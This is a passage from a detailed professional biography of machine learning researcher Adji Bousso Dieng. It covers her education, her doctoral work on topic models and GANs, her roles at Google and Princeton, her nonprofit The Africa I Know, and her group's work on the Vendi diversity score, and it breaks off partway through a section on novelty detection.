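# Adji Bousso Dieng: A Professional Biography, from Senegal to Columbia, Google and Princeton

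## Education and doctoral research, from Kaolack to Columbia (to 2020)

Adji Bousso Dieng is a Senegalese computer scientist and statistician who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs find patterns in data. She has been an assistant professor of computer science since September 2021 at Princeton University, where she leads Vertaix, a research group at the intersection of artificial intelligence and the natural sciences.

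### School in Kaolack and Paris

Dieng grew up in Kaolack, a trading town in Senegal's peanut-farming region about three hours from Dakar, and went to public school there. Senegalese schools follow the French curriculum, and she rates the teaching in most subjects highly, but not the computing lessons. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation interview, published in The African Mirror as *New website by Senegalese AI expert spotlights Africans in STEM*, she recalled a single room of old computers where teachers gave pupils a sentence to type into Microsoft Word. She did not know that computer science existed as a subject.

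Dieng was good at mathematics and physics but did not know what anyone did with them after school until she attended a summer camp run by the Pathfinder Foundation for Education and Development. Its founder, Cheick Modibo Diarra, is a Malian astrophysicist who worked at NASA and later served as Mali's prime minister. Dieng told Sharlach (2021), in *Adji Bousso Dieng on AI, breaking barriers, and computing as empowerment*, that the foundation's camps brought together the three girls with the best grades from each of about a dozen countries in West and North Africa. Her camp was in Burkina Faso, where she represented Senegal. Diarra was the first African she had met who had made a successful career out of mathematics and science, and for a time she wanted to be an astrophysicist too.

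Dieng won a competitive science examination in high school and left Kaolack in 2006, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. Scholarships from the Senegalese government and Diarra's foundation paid for her to study abroad. She chose France partly because its education system resembled the one she knew.

Engineering students in France usually spend two years after the baccalauréat in *classes préparatoires*, intensive courses in mathematics and physics offered by certain secondary schools. They then take competitive exams for places at the *grandes écoles*, selective schools outside the ordinary university system. Three more years at an engineering school lead to the Diplôme d'Ingénieur, a state-regulated title at master's level. In the acknowledgements to her doctoral thesis, *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling* (2020), Dieng thanks three people from the Lycée Henri-IV in Paris, a school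 well known for its preparatory classes. She had already finished high school in Senegal, so she very probably went there for those classes. She earned her Diplôme d'Ingénieur at Télécom Paris, then called Télécom ParisTech, where Eric Moulines and François Roueff taught her statistics and probability. She also learned to program while in France.

She had always wanted to reach the United States. Through a dual-degree programme, she combined the French diploma with a master's in applied statistics from Cornell University, where she has said Martin Wells and David Lifka gave her the chance to try data and computing on concrete problems. She also interned at Weill Cornell Medical College. She then worked at the World Bank for a year, in about 2013–14 judging by the start of her doctorate at Columbia in 2014. She left the bank largely because she thought a PhD would let her do more effective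 work.

### What the thesis set out to do

Dieng arrived at Columbia interested in how data could guide decisions, for example in recommender systems, which suggest films or products. According to the Columbia University Department of Statistics' *Congratulations to our Phd Alum, Adji Bousso Dieng* (2023), she chose machine learning because she expected it to spread into every area of society. Her advisers were David Blei and John Paisley.

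The thesis starts from probabilistic models, which describe how data could have arisen by chance from hidden causes. For an archive of newspaper articles, a modeller might assume that a set of themes runs through the archive, that each article mixes them in its own proportions, and that every word comes from one of the themes. The themes and proportions are called latent variables because nobody observes them. The modeller uses the articles to infer a probability distribution over the latent variables, which shows their likely values and how uncertain they are. Calculating this distribution exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers commonly use variational inference, which searches a family of simpler distributions for a close approximation.

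People can interpret such a model because its parts stand for something, but its rigidity kept it out of much work on images and language. Neural networks fit complicated data very well, but their inner quantities have no plain meaning and their stated confidence is often unreliable. Dieng proposed putting neural networks inside probabilistic models, so that the latent variables keep their meaning and a network supplies the complicated link between them and the data. Other researchers were taking a similar approach. Masegosa, Cabañas and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Models with Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed methods for combining the two and credited advances in variational inference with making them feasible.

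When a latent variable model includes a flexible enough neural network, it can reproduce the data while the latent variables stop being useful summaries of it, a failure known as latent variable collapse. Part of Dieng's thesis addresses this problem with a class of models she named deep generative skip models and a training method called reweighted expectation maximization. The method optimises a closer approximation to the probability of the data than the usual lower bound. Dieng said she wanted models to have interpretable parts so that people could build in their knowledge of a field and have some control over the model's behaviour, which matters in health care and science.

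### TopicRNN and the embedded topic model

During her doctorate, Dieng interned at Microsoft Research, Facebook AI Research and DeepMind. At Microsoft she worked on a weakness in the language models of the time. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Many of the best in 2016 were recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process a text one word at a time and carry a running summary, the hidden state, from step to step. The hidden state can in principle hold information from any distance back, but training seldom achieves this, and the predictions depend mostly on nearby words.

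Topic models, by contrast, represent each document in a collection as a mixture of themes, where each theme is a pattern of word use. The standard topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei and two colleagues published in 2003, ignores word order. It can identify what a document is about but is poor at predicting the next word.

Dieng, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *TopicRNN*, joined the two in a single model, which generates a document as follows:

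1. Draw a topic vector $\theta$ for the whole document from a Gaussian distribution.
2. At each position $t$, compute the hidden state $h_t$ from the previous word and the previous hidden state.
3. From $h_t$, draw an indicator $l_t$, which is 1 if the next word is a stop word (a word such as "the" or "of" that carries little meaning) and 0 if it is not.
4. Draw the next word, giving word $i$ a probability proportional to $\exp\left(v_i^\top h_t + (1 - l_t)\, b_i^\top \theta\right)$.

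Here $v_i$ and $b_i$ are vectors learned for each word in the vocabulary. For a stop word, the second term is zero and the probabilities depend only on the local context. For any other word, the document's topics also raise or lower the probabilities. Another network estimates $\theta$ from the counts of the non-stop words, and all parts of the model are trained together. In earlier work, Mikolov and Zweig had computed the topics beforehand and fed them to the recurrent network as extra input.

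The main test used Wall Street Journal text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection, with 930,000 words and symbols for training and 82,000 for testing. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the words that come next, so a lower score is better.

| Test perplexity on the Penn Treebank | 10 units | 100 units | 300 units |
|---|---|---|---|
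| RNN alone | 225.0 | 142.1 | 124.7 |
| RNN with precomputed LDA topics | 187.4 | 126.4 | 113.7 |
| TopicRNN | 172.2 | 122.3 | 112.2 |
| TopicGRU (TopicRNN with gated units) | 166.7 | 112.4 | 97.3 |

TopicRNN beat the earlier method at every network size, but its lead shrank from 15.2 points in the smallest network to 1.5 in the largest. The bigger gains at 300 units came in versions that used gated units, a more elaborate kind of recurrent cell, and the comparison included no gated network of that size without topics. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the larger models' improvement came from the topics.

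Dieng and colleagues also used the model to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They trained it on 65,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database without using the labels, then trained a small classifier on its internal summaries of 25,000 labelled reviews. The error rate was 6.28%, against 5.91% for the best method then known, which used labels when extracting its features. The run took about 78 hours on a MacBook Pro. The model's sample text was on topic but barely grammatical. Other researchers later extended the approach to conversation and to predicting which patients would return to hospital. However, the transformer, a 2017 network design that processes all the words of a passage together, soon displaced recurrent networks in language modelling.

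TopicRNN needed a list of stop words in advance, and users of ordinary topic models had to remove both the most common and the rarest words to get readable themes. In *Topic Modeling in Embedding Spaces*, Dieng, Ruiz and Blei (2019) addressed this problem with the embedded topic model. It represents words and topics as points in one space, where words of similar meaning lie close together. A topic gives high probability to words whose vectors align with its own: $\beta_k = \mathrm{softmax}(\rho^\top \alpha_k)$, where $\rho$ is the matrix of word vectors and $\alpha_k$ is the point for topic $k$. The model produced readable topics from 1.8 million *New York Times* articles, even with vocabularies of up to 212,237 words. With stop words left in, a version using ready-made word vectors scored 0.0405 for topic quality, against 0.0173 for LDA, because it gathered the stop words into a few topics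 of their own. One of the score's two components was diversity, the share of distinct words among the top 25 of every topic. One rival model predicted the newspaper text better but did not produce usable topics. The embedded topic model was still in use in 2024, when *Embedded Topic Models Enhanced by Wikification* extended it by linking words in a text to Wikipedia entries.

### Prescribed generative adversarial networks

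Dieng's internship at DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory, turned her to images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers $z$ into artificial data $\tilde{x}(z)$, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an item is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise the following quantity and adjusting the generator to lower it:

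$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real } x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(\tilde{x}(z))\right)\right]$$

The generator can do well in this contest by producing a few kinds of output convincingly and missing the rest of the data's range, a problem called mode collapse. In her interview with Sharlach, Dieng gave the example of a GAN trained mostly on white faces that outputs only lighter complexions and so could never produce a picture of her.

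A natural remedy is to reward the generator for entropy, a measure of how widely a probability distribution spreads. The obstacle is that an ordinary GAN defines a procedure for making samples and no probability density, and without a density there is no entropy to compute. Dieng, Ruiz and colleagues (2019), in *Prescribed Generative Adversarial Networks*, got round this by adding random noise to the generator's output. Each $z$ then yields a small Gaussian cloud in place of a single point, and the average over all the clouds is a proper density $p_\theta$. The generator can now minimise

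$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PresGAN}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} - \lambda\, \mathcal{H}(p_\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The entropy itself remains too hard to calculate, but training needs only its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network. Estimating that gradient means sampling the values of $z$ that could have produced a given image. This is usually slow, but here one such value is already known, namely the $z$ that did produce it, and a sampler that starts there needs only a few steps. The method also adds the same amount of noise to the real images; otherwise the discriminator could spot the fakes by their noise.

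Dieng and colleagues tested their version of the GAN on a toy target of ten clusters of points arranged in a ring. They chose settings that made a standard GAN collapse, and it missed four clusters, while their version found all ten with the same settings. They noted that a standard GAN with better settings could also have succeeded, so the test illustrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it is needed.

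StackedMNIST is a harder test. Each image overlays three handwritten digits, which makes 1,000 possible combinations. The team generated 10,000 images from each model and counted a combination as covered if a classifier recognised it at least once. The standard network, DCGAN, covered 392 on average over five runs. Two earlier remedies, VEEGAN and PacGAN, reached about 762 and 992, and the new method reached 999.6. In further runs that kept the noise but removed the entropy term by setting $\lambda$ to zero, coverage was only 418, so the entropy term accounted for nearly all the improvement. The value of $\lambda$ also needed tuning. At $\lambda = 0.5$ coverage fell back to 907, because the push for variety began to override the data. The team left the choice of the best value to future work.

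The test closest to Dieng's example of the faces used unbalanced data. The team cut some of the ten digits in MNIST, the source of StackedMNIST, to 5 training examples each and left the others with 5,000. As more digits became rare, the three competing methods dropped some of them, while the new one kept all ten. Researchers had mostly studied mode collapse as a problem of too many categories, and this result showed that it can occur with only ten if the data is unbalanced. For actual faces, the team measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. The new method scored 29.1 on a set of celebrity portraits, compared with 39.0 for DCGAN, and 12.15 on photographs from Flickr, compared with 14.72 for StyleGAN, a newer network.

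The added noise also gave the model a density, so it could be scored on how much probability it gives to images it has not seen. The variational autoencoder, a rival design that trains directly towards such a score, still scored much better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the entropy term closed about two fifths of the gap between the GAN and the autoencoder. On MNIST, where no mode collapse had occurred, it closed almost none of the gap. The team concluded that mode collapse cannot be the whole reason GANs do badly on this measure.

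The paper lists Dieng at Columbia and one co-author, Michalis Titsias, at DeepMind. It became the last main chapter of her thesis, and Columbia awarded her the doctorate in May 2020.

### Honours for the doctoral work

Dieng received two honours before she finished her doctorate. In October 2019, Columbia GSAS announced in *GSAS Student Successes* (2019) that she had won the Google PhD Fellowship in Machine Learning and that the University of Maryland's Center for Machine Learning had named her a Rising Star in the field. The school described the research behind these honours as unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data. Dieng acknowledges the Google fellowship in the papers on the embedded topic model and prescribed GANs.

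Dieng's finished thesis won the 2020 Savage Award for applied methodology, while Tommaso Rigon of the University of Milano-Bicocca won the prize for theory and methods, as the Institute of Mathematical Statistics reported in *ISBA Savage Awards* (2021). The International Society for Bayesian Analysis gives the two prizes each year to dissertations in Bayesian statistics, which expresses uncertainty about unknown quantities as probabilities and revises them in the light of data. The applied prize is for a new Bayesian analysis of a substantive problem that could change statistical practice in some field, according to *ISBA Accepting Submissions for Savage Award* in Amstat News. Princeton Alumni Weekly reported that Dieng was the first Black woman to receive the award since its creation in 1977.

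## Google, the Princeton appointment and The Africa I Know (2020–2021)

In the sixteen months after she finished her doctorate in May 2020, Dieng became a research scientist at Google, founded a nonprofit called The Africa I Know and became an assistant professor at Princeton. She was at Google by 30 August 2020, when Forbes published Wight's (2020) profile of her, *This AI Expert From Senegal Is Helping Showcase Africans In STEM*. The nonprofit's website went live on 1 September. Princeton formally appointed her in October 2020, according to Sharlach, and she started there in September 2021.

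The press reported Dieng's Princeton appointment before it was formal. Wight called Dieng an incoming member of the computer science faculty, and Princeton University relayed Wight's article on a page with the same title. By mid-September, the Thomson Reuters Foundation had also reported the news in its interview with Dieng. Dieng had probably accepted an offer by late August, before the university formally approved the appointment.

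### Research scientist at Google

Dieng's employer at Google appears under three names. *Consistency Regularization for Variational Auto-Encoders*, which she published with Sinha in 2021, lists her affiliations as Princeton and Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups. Her Princeton University department profile and an undated TWIML profile, both titled *Adji Bousso Dieng*, list Google AI, a label the company used for its AI research in general. An author note in Time lists Google DeepMind. This change of name is very probably due to the April 2023 merger of Google Brain with DeepMind, where Dieng had been an intern, to form Google DeepMind.

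Princeton University's *Dieng wins NSF CAREER award for research on a new AI paradigm* (2026) gives the clearest dates, listing Dieng as a research scientist at Google DeepMind from 2020 to 2025. If she began at Google Brain, the article uses the later name for the whole period. The department profile and TWIML still list the job as current. Princeton Alumni Weekly called it a research fellowship in 2021, but Dieng's own profiles say research scientist. By Princeton's dates, she held the Google and Princeton posts at the same time for more than three years.

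Little about her work at Google is public. At least two papers list her Google affiliation. One, written with Samarth Sinha of the University of Toronto, concerns variational autoencoders, the type of model that had scored better than her GANs at assigning probability to new images. A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over latent variables $z$, and the decoder turns values of $z$ back into an image. Other programs can use the latent variables as a compact summary of the image.

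Tilting a handwritten 7 by ten degrees leaves it a 7, so the summary ought to change very little. Sinha and Dieng showed that the encoder tends to put the original and the altered copy far apart, even after training on both. They added a penalty for this and trained the model to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x})\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid \tilde{x}) \,\|\, q(z \mid x)\right)\right].$$

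Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the autoencoder's usual objective, $\tilde{x}$ is a copy of the image after a small random rotation, shift or change of scale, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another.

Sinha and Dieng tested the summaries by training a simple classifier to recognise what was in each image from its summary alone. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 32.6% with an ordinary autoencoder, 40.1% when training included the altered copies, and 44.7% with the penalty as well, so the copies accounted for more than half of the gain. With a variant called the importance-weighted autoencoder, the copies raised accuracy only from 35.8% to 37.1%, and the penalty raised it to 44.8%. The method also worked on three-dimensional shapes, and in a much larger autoencoder it gave the best scores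 then known for predicting unseen images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The penalty's weight, $\lambda$, needed tuning, as did the weight of the entropy term in Dieng's GANs. On MNIST, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 improved predictions of unseen digits, while a $\lambda$ of 1 made them slightly worse than those of the ordinary autoencoder.

*Markov Chain Score Ascent* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2022) lists Dieng's affiliation as Princeton alone, without Google. The paper is about variational inference, which approximates a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one. The usual method measures the difference between the two by averaging over the simple distribution, which is easy to sample. Averaging over the true distribution can give better estimates of uncertainty, but it requires samples from a distribution that cannot be sampled directly. Earlier researchers had approximated those samples with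 Markov chains, random walks that in the long run visit each value as often as the true distribution would produce it. Kim and colleagues worked out how quickly such methods converge and designed a version with a slower random walk but less noisy updates.

The second paper with a Google affiliation is closer to Dieng's work on mode collapse. In *Beyond Aesthetics*, Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) examined how well text-to-image models depict different cultures. Five of the eight team members were at Google Research, and Dieng listed Princeton and Google DeepMind as affiliations. The team distinguished two kinds of failure. A model may draw a specific thing wrongly, as one did with the Jagannath Temple in India, or it may produce the same few kinds of image each time it is given an open request, such as one for a picture of a Nigerian dish.

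To judge variety, the team needed a catalogue of items from each culture. They started from general entries in Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, and followed links to narrower entries for up to four steps, keeping every item with a country attached. For example, the database lists Italy as the country of origin for filone, a type of bread, but lists no country for bread itself. The search produced about 500,000 entries. The team then used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, to remove errors, and GPT-4 to add missing popular items. The final catalogue had about 300,000 entries, covering food, landmarks and art from Brazil, France, India, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Turkey and the United States.

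To test accuracy, Kannen and colleagues chose 1,000 well-known items, using the number of Google search results in each country as a rough guide to popularity and then checking the list by hand. Raters from each country judged whether each picture showed something from their country, how well it matched the description and how realistic it looked. The team found substantial gaps even for these well-known items. To measure variety, they used a version of the Vendi Score, which came from Dieng's Princeton group. The catalogue treats cultures as countries, and the team acknowledged that their choice of eight countries might be a biased sample of the world.

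### The Princeton appointment

Princeton hired Dieng as a tenure-track assistant professor, according to Vertaix's *AI expert Adji Bousso Dieng to become first Black female faculty member*. Sharlach, writing for the university, reported that the engineering school had gone 100 years without a Black woman on its faculty, and that the computer science department had never had a Black faculty member before Dieng.

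The press used other wordings. Wight wrote that Dieng was about to be one of the first Black women on a computer science faculty in the Ivy League, a group of eight private universities that includes Princeton. This covers more universities but is vaguer about her place among those women. In August 2023, an interviewer for the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences called her, in its *Community Perspective*, the second Black woman in a tenure-track computer science post in the Ivy League. The interviewer also limited the claim that she was the first in Princeton's engineering school to tenure-track faculty, which Sharlach had not done. In Senegal, SenePlus' *Adji Bousso Dieng* drew on the Forbes article and opened by calling her the first Black woman to join the engineering school. Because this omits the word "faculty", a reader could think the school had never had a Black woman as a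 student.

Dieng saw the appointment as progress that had come late. She told Sharlach that Princeton had once shut out Black students and women, and that its engineering school had taken 100 years to appoint a Black woman. She hoped people would eventually not need to celebrate such appointments, saying "it should be normalized". Until then, she thought others who looked like her could take hers as proof that they could do it too.

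Dieng had not had a Black lecturer since leaving Senegal. She told Wight that as a first-year doctoral student she looked up the people behind the Rao–Blackwell theorem, a standard result on improving statistical estimates, and was overjoyed to find that David Blackwell was Black. Blackwell was the first African American to gain tenure at the University of California, Berkeley. Dieng told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that she would make sure to admit students from everywhere.

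The plan for her laboratory that Dieng described to Sharlach in May 2021 grew out of her thesis. She had so far applied her models to images and language. At Princeton she wanted the models to include more of what experts in health care and the sciences already know, and she wanted people in those fields to be able to trust how the models behave. She expected to need collaborators in biology and health care, and she hoped to work with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy on requirements that come from society at large, such as fairness and privacy. In autumn 2021, her first term, she taught a course on the foundations of probabilistic modelling.

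### The Africa I Know

The idea for the nonprofit took shape during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation interview, Dieng recalled that people around her expected the disease to be disastrous in Africa, and that she kept telling them Africans were coping well. She told Wight that the media overlooked several African countries' successful use of technology against the virus, and that this led her to launch sooner than planned. She also had an older reason, which was to give young Africans the kind of example she had lacked until she met Cheick Modibo Diarra.

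The website has three sections. "Inspire" profiles Africans with careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. "Inform" covers Africans who use technology to solve practical problems in areas such as farming, health and education. "Educate" covers parts of African history that Dieng thinks others neglect, including African contributions to higher education and women's rights. At its launch, young volunteers from every region of the continent worked on the site in English and French.

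By May 2021 Dieng said the nonprofit aimed not only to publish but also to give young Africans resources and opportunities to study science and technology. Its oldest programme of this kind, a yearly door-to-door campaign in Senegal, began in October 2021. The organisation works with local groups to give school supplies to children in poor neighbourhoods and urge families to keep their children, especially girls, in school. The Africa I Know's *TAIK Education Fund* puts the number of children helped at 1,100. A scholars programme, which took its first applications in 2022, offers strong high school students money and advice for applying to universities at home or abroad, then mentors them until they graduate.

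The organisation also publishes lists of inspiring Africans and effective organisations in science and technology, and holds webinars. It holds its main online event on 25 May to celebrate Africa Day and its own anniversary. The website opened on 1 September, so the organisation may count its founding from an earlier date. Guests have included the Senegalese philosopher Souleymane Bachir Diagne and Ameenah Gurib-Fakim, a biodiversity scientist and former president of Mauritius.

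The first AI camp came later, from 12 to 16 August 2024, at Mekelle University in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia where a war had ended less than two years before. It took 105 high school students, many of them survivors of the war, and The Africa I Know describes the training as fully funded. The students learned the basics of artificial intelligence and programming, then formed teams for a hackathon, a short contest to build projects. They chose problems in their own communities, including access to schools and health care and the treatment of post-traumatic stress. According to Mekelle University, the organisation gave awards to the best three projects. The senior trainer was Kaleab Alemayehu, a features editor at the nonprofit and a doctoral candidate at the University of Pennsylvania.

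Both accounts of the camp come from its organisers, who were enthusiastic about the students' progress but reported no test results or later follow-up. The organisation planned camps in Ethiopia and Cameroon for 2025, with applications due by 30 June.

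## Vertaix and the measurement of diversity (2021–2026)

At Princeton, Dieng founded Vertaix to develop machine learning methods for the natural sciences. She told Schmidt Sciences that the name refers to a vertex, the point in geometry where things connect, because she wants AI to connect the sciences. She also wanted its members to have different backgrounds and skills.

Amey Pasarkar, a graduate student at Princeton's Lewis-Sigler Institute for Integrative Genomics, and Quan Nguyen of the computer science department have published with the group, as has Andre Niyongabo Rubungo, who won a best poster award at the Materials Research Society's autumn meeting in 2023. Doctoral students can join through the computer science programme or, according to Vertaix, through materials science. Dieng also has ties to chemical and biological engineering, the Princeton Materials Institute and the High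 Meadows Environmental Institute. By June 2026 Princeton also listed affiliations with its centres for precision health, quantum science and energy. She told Schmidt Sciences that her favourite collaborators were experimentalists, who could make and test the structures her methods found. One difficulty was finding a language that both machine learning researchers and scientists would understand.

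### How the Vendi Score works

The group's first paper dealt with a problem left over from Dieng's thesis. To measure mode collapse, she had counted how many labelled combinations of digits a GAN produced, which works only when the data have labels. Other measures compare a model's output with a reference collection, or apply to only one kind of data. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposed a measure that needs only the items and a way to judge how similar any two are.

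They started from ecology. Ecologists often describe a habitat by its effective number of species, the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. Ten equally common species give an effective number of 10, but if one species makes up nearly the whole population, the number is close to 1. This requires someone to sort the animals into species first. Friedman and Dieng replaced the sorting with pairwise comparisons:

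1. Choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for completely unrelated ones.
2. Compare all $n$ items with one another and enter the results in an $n \times n$ matrix $K$, which has ones on its diagonal.
3. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$. For a suitable similarity function these are never negative, and they always add up to 1, so they can play the part of the species' shares.
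4. Compute the exponential of their entropy, counting $0 \log 0$ as 0:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

With two items of similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. Small collections then score as follows:

| Collection | Eigenvalues of $K/n$ | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated items | 1/2, 1/2 | 2 |
| Two items of similarity 0.5 | 3/4, 1/4 | about 1.75 |
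| Two identical items | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Two identical items and an unrelated third | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | about 1.89 |

The last case has three items but scores below 2, because the copy adds nothing new and makes the collection less balanced. In general, the score ranges from 1, when all the items are identical, to $n$, when they are all unrelated. The same entropy is used in quantum mechanics to measure uncertainty about a physical system's state. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, and "Vendi" is short for "von Neumann diversity".

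*Cousins of the Vendi Score* (2023), by Pasarkar and Dieng, extended the formula to a family of scores with an adjustable order $q$:

$$\mathrm{VS}_q = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The original score is the limit as $q$ approaches 1. A low order gives rare items more weight, while at a high order the largest group dominates the score. For the three items in the last row of the table, the score is about 1.99 at $q = 0.1$, 1.8 at $q = 2$ and 1.5 at infinite $q$. Pasarkar and Dieng recommended orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, and infinite order for detecting duplicates or a model that has memorised its training data.

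### Tests on molecules and images

Chemists who use generative models usually measure variety as one minus the average similarity between molecules. Friedman and Dieng compared this measure with the Vendi Score on 2,500 molecules from each of several models. The usual measure placed a hidden Markov model among the most diverse, while the Vendi Score ranked it last. The model had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, but the clusters differed so much from one another that the average similarity stayed low.

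Friedman and Dieng also returned to StackedMNIST, the test with 1,000 combinations of three digits. They compared two GANs that covered every combination, one of them the prescribed GAN from Dieng's thesis. They measured how similar two images were by comparing the probabilities that a classifier assigned to each combination. They also calculated the effective number of combinations from the classifier's predictions alone, to see whether some combinations were more common than others.

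| Source of images | Combinations covered | Effective number of combinations | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-conditioned GAN | 1,000 | 921.0 | 746.7 |
| Prescribed GAN | 1,000 | 948.7 | 866.6 |
| Original data | 1,000 | 950.8 | 943.7 |

Both GANs were less diverse than the data, although the usual count gave all three collections the maximum score. Uneven frequencies explain little of the prescribed GAN's shortfall, since its effective number of combinations nearly matched that of the data. The last two columns would be equal if the classifier labeled every image with certainty, so the difference between them comes from images it could not classify clearly. Part of the GANs' lower score may therefore reflect badly drawn digits rather than a narrower range of them.

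For photographs, the similarity function compared features extracted by Inception, a standard image-recognition network. The training images of CIFAR-10 scored 19.5, while the best of three generative models reached 16.9. The gap was much larger on small ImageNet pictures, a far more varied collection, where the training images scored 43.9 and the best model 24.3.

A high diversity score does not mean that the output is good. As Friedman and Dieng pointed out, random noise can score very well, so the measure needs a separate check on quality. The score also depends on the similarity function. A function that treats small differences as large makes every collection look diverse, and a poorly chosen one can bias the result. For example, when Friedman and Dieng compared photographs in 100 categories pixel by pixel, pictures of aquarium fish were among the most varied because they differed in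 colour, brightness and orientation, while pictures of cockroaches were among the least varied, partly because many had white backgrounds.

### Cost and sample size

Finding the eigenvalues of an $n \times n$ matrix takes time proportional to $n^3$, so doubling the size of the collection makes the calculation take about eight times as long. Friedman and Dieng described a faster method for items that a neural network has already converted into lists of $d$ numbers. If the similarity between two items is the dot product of their lists, a $d \times d$ matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and the time grows in proportion to $n$. Where no such lists exist, the Nyström method estimates the result from a sample of the matrix's columns.

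A modest sample requires less computation but doesn't always give an accurate score. Friedman and Dieng cited a result that the error in the entropy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) replied that this may guarantee little at computationally practical sample sizes, which seldom exceed 20,000. They calculated the score for growing samples of ImageNet photographs, each represented by 768 numbers. With cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, the score had almost settled by 5,000 photographs. With a Gaussian function, which can distinguish items in unlimited detail, it was still rising markedly at 20,000. In that case the score depends on the sample size, so comparing collections of different sizes can mislead.

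Ospanov and Farnia proposed keeping only the $t$ largest eigenvalues and dividing the rest of the total equally among them. They proved that a sample size proportional to $t$ is then enough, and that the Nyström method and a newer shortcut called FKEA in effect estimate this truncated score. Another solution is to use order 2, which they proved converges with any similarity function. Both solutions gain stability by giving less weight to the smallest eigenvalues, which makes them less sensitive to the rare items that show up there.

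### Virus variants and wildlife photographs

Public health laboratories track a virus by sorting its genetic sequences into named variants, but a new variant has no name when it first appears. In *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues (2025) tried the score on British sequences of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. The team included Dieng and researchers from Princeton's environmental institute and its department of ecology and evolutionary biology. They measured the similarity of two sequences as the share of genetic letters that match. Because laboratories sequenced a few hundred samples in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, the team calculated the score on sets of 100 sequences and averaged the results.

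The results depended heavily on the order $q$. At high orders, measured diversity jumped when a very different variant began to circulate alongside the old one. At $q = 0.1$, it did not jump, but fell as the new variant took over, because that variant's sequences were nearly all alike. In simulations of an emerging variant, the low-order score fell consistently, while a standard measure, the average number of differences between sequences, could rise or fall.

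Nielsen and colleagues scored the diversity of each branch of the virus's family tree separately to find where a new variant might be. They used 6,686 sequences from 5 December 2021, of which 3.7% belonged to Omicron BA.1 and the rest to Delta. Two sequences of the same virus match at almost every letter, so all the scores were only slightly above 1, and the team compared the excess over 1. The Omicron branch's excess was less than half that of the least diverse Delta branch. In a tree from 5 November 2020, the lowest-scoring branch was Alpha, which had no formal classification yet.

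The Alpha tree is better evidence of early warning, because the World Health Organization had named Omicron nine days before the date of the Omicron tree. Both trees come from times when a new variant is now known to have been spreading, so they cannot show how often the method would raise a false alarm. Nielsen and colleagues warned that heavy sampling of a single outbreak would produce a low-diversity branch with no evolutionary meaning. They proposed the score to supplement existing surveillance.

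Nguyen and Dieng also used the score to decide which data are worth a person's time. Scientists usually measure what they expect to learn from an observation by mutual information, the average drop in uncertainty about one quantity after seeing another. *Vendi Information Gain* (2025) argued that mutual information is a poor fit, partly because it is the same in both directions, while learning about one thing from another has a direction. It also doesn't account for how similar the possible answers are. Nguyen and Dieng proposed measuring the drop in the logarithm of the Vendi Score instead.

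In *Vendi Information Gain for Active Learning and its Application to Ecology*, Nguyen and Dieng (2025) tested the idea on Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras in Tanzania. People must label some of the pictures before a program can learn to recognise the animals in the rest. For each unlabelled picture, the method tries the three most likely labels in turn, briefly retraining the classifier as if each were correct. The classifier then produces 100 sets of guesses for all the unlabelled pictures, with random parts of its network switched off each time. If the sets now agree more closely, their Vendi Score falls, which means that the label would reduce uncertainty about many other pictures. The method selects the pictures with the largest expected fall for labelling.

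With 500 labels, chosen 20 at a time by the new method, the classifier named about 88% of the test pictures correctly. Four established selection methods reached about 75% with the same number of labels, a level the new method had reached with only 150. Training on all 5,585 available pictures still gave higher accuracy, at 99%. The new method took about four seconds to evaluate each candidate, which comes to more than five hours for 5,000 pictures evaluated one after another. Nguyen and Dieng suggested searching only a random part of very large collections.

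### Recognising the unfamiliar

A classifier will usually assign even an object it has never seen to one of the categories it knows, often with high confidence. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treated the detection of such objects as a question of diversity: an unfamiliar picture should add more variety to a category than another typical member would. For a picture $x$ and the training pictures $X_c$ of category $c$, they defined its novelty as

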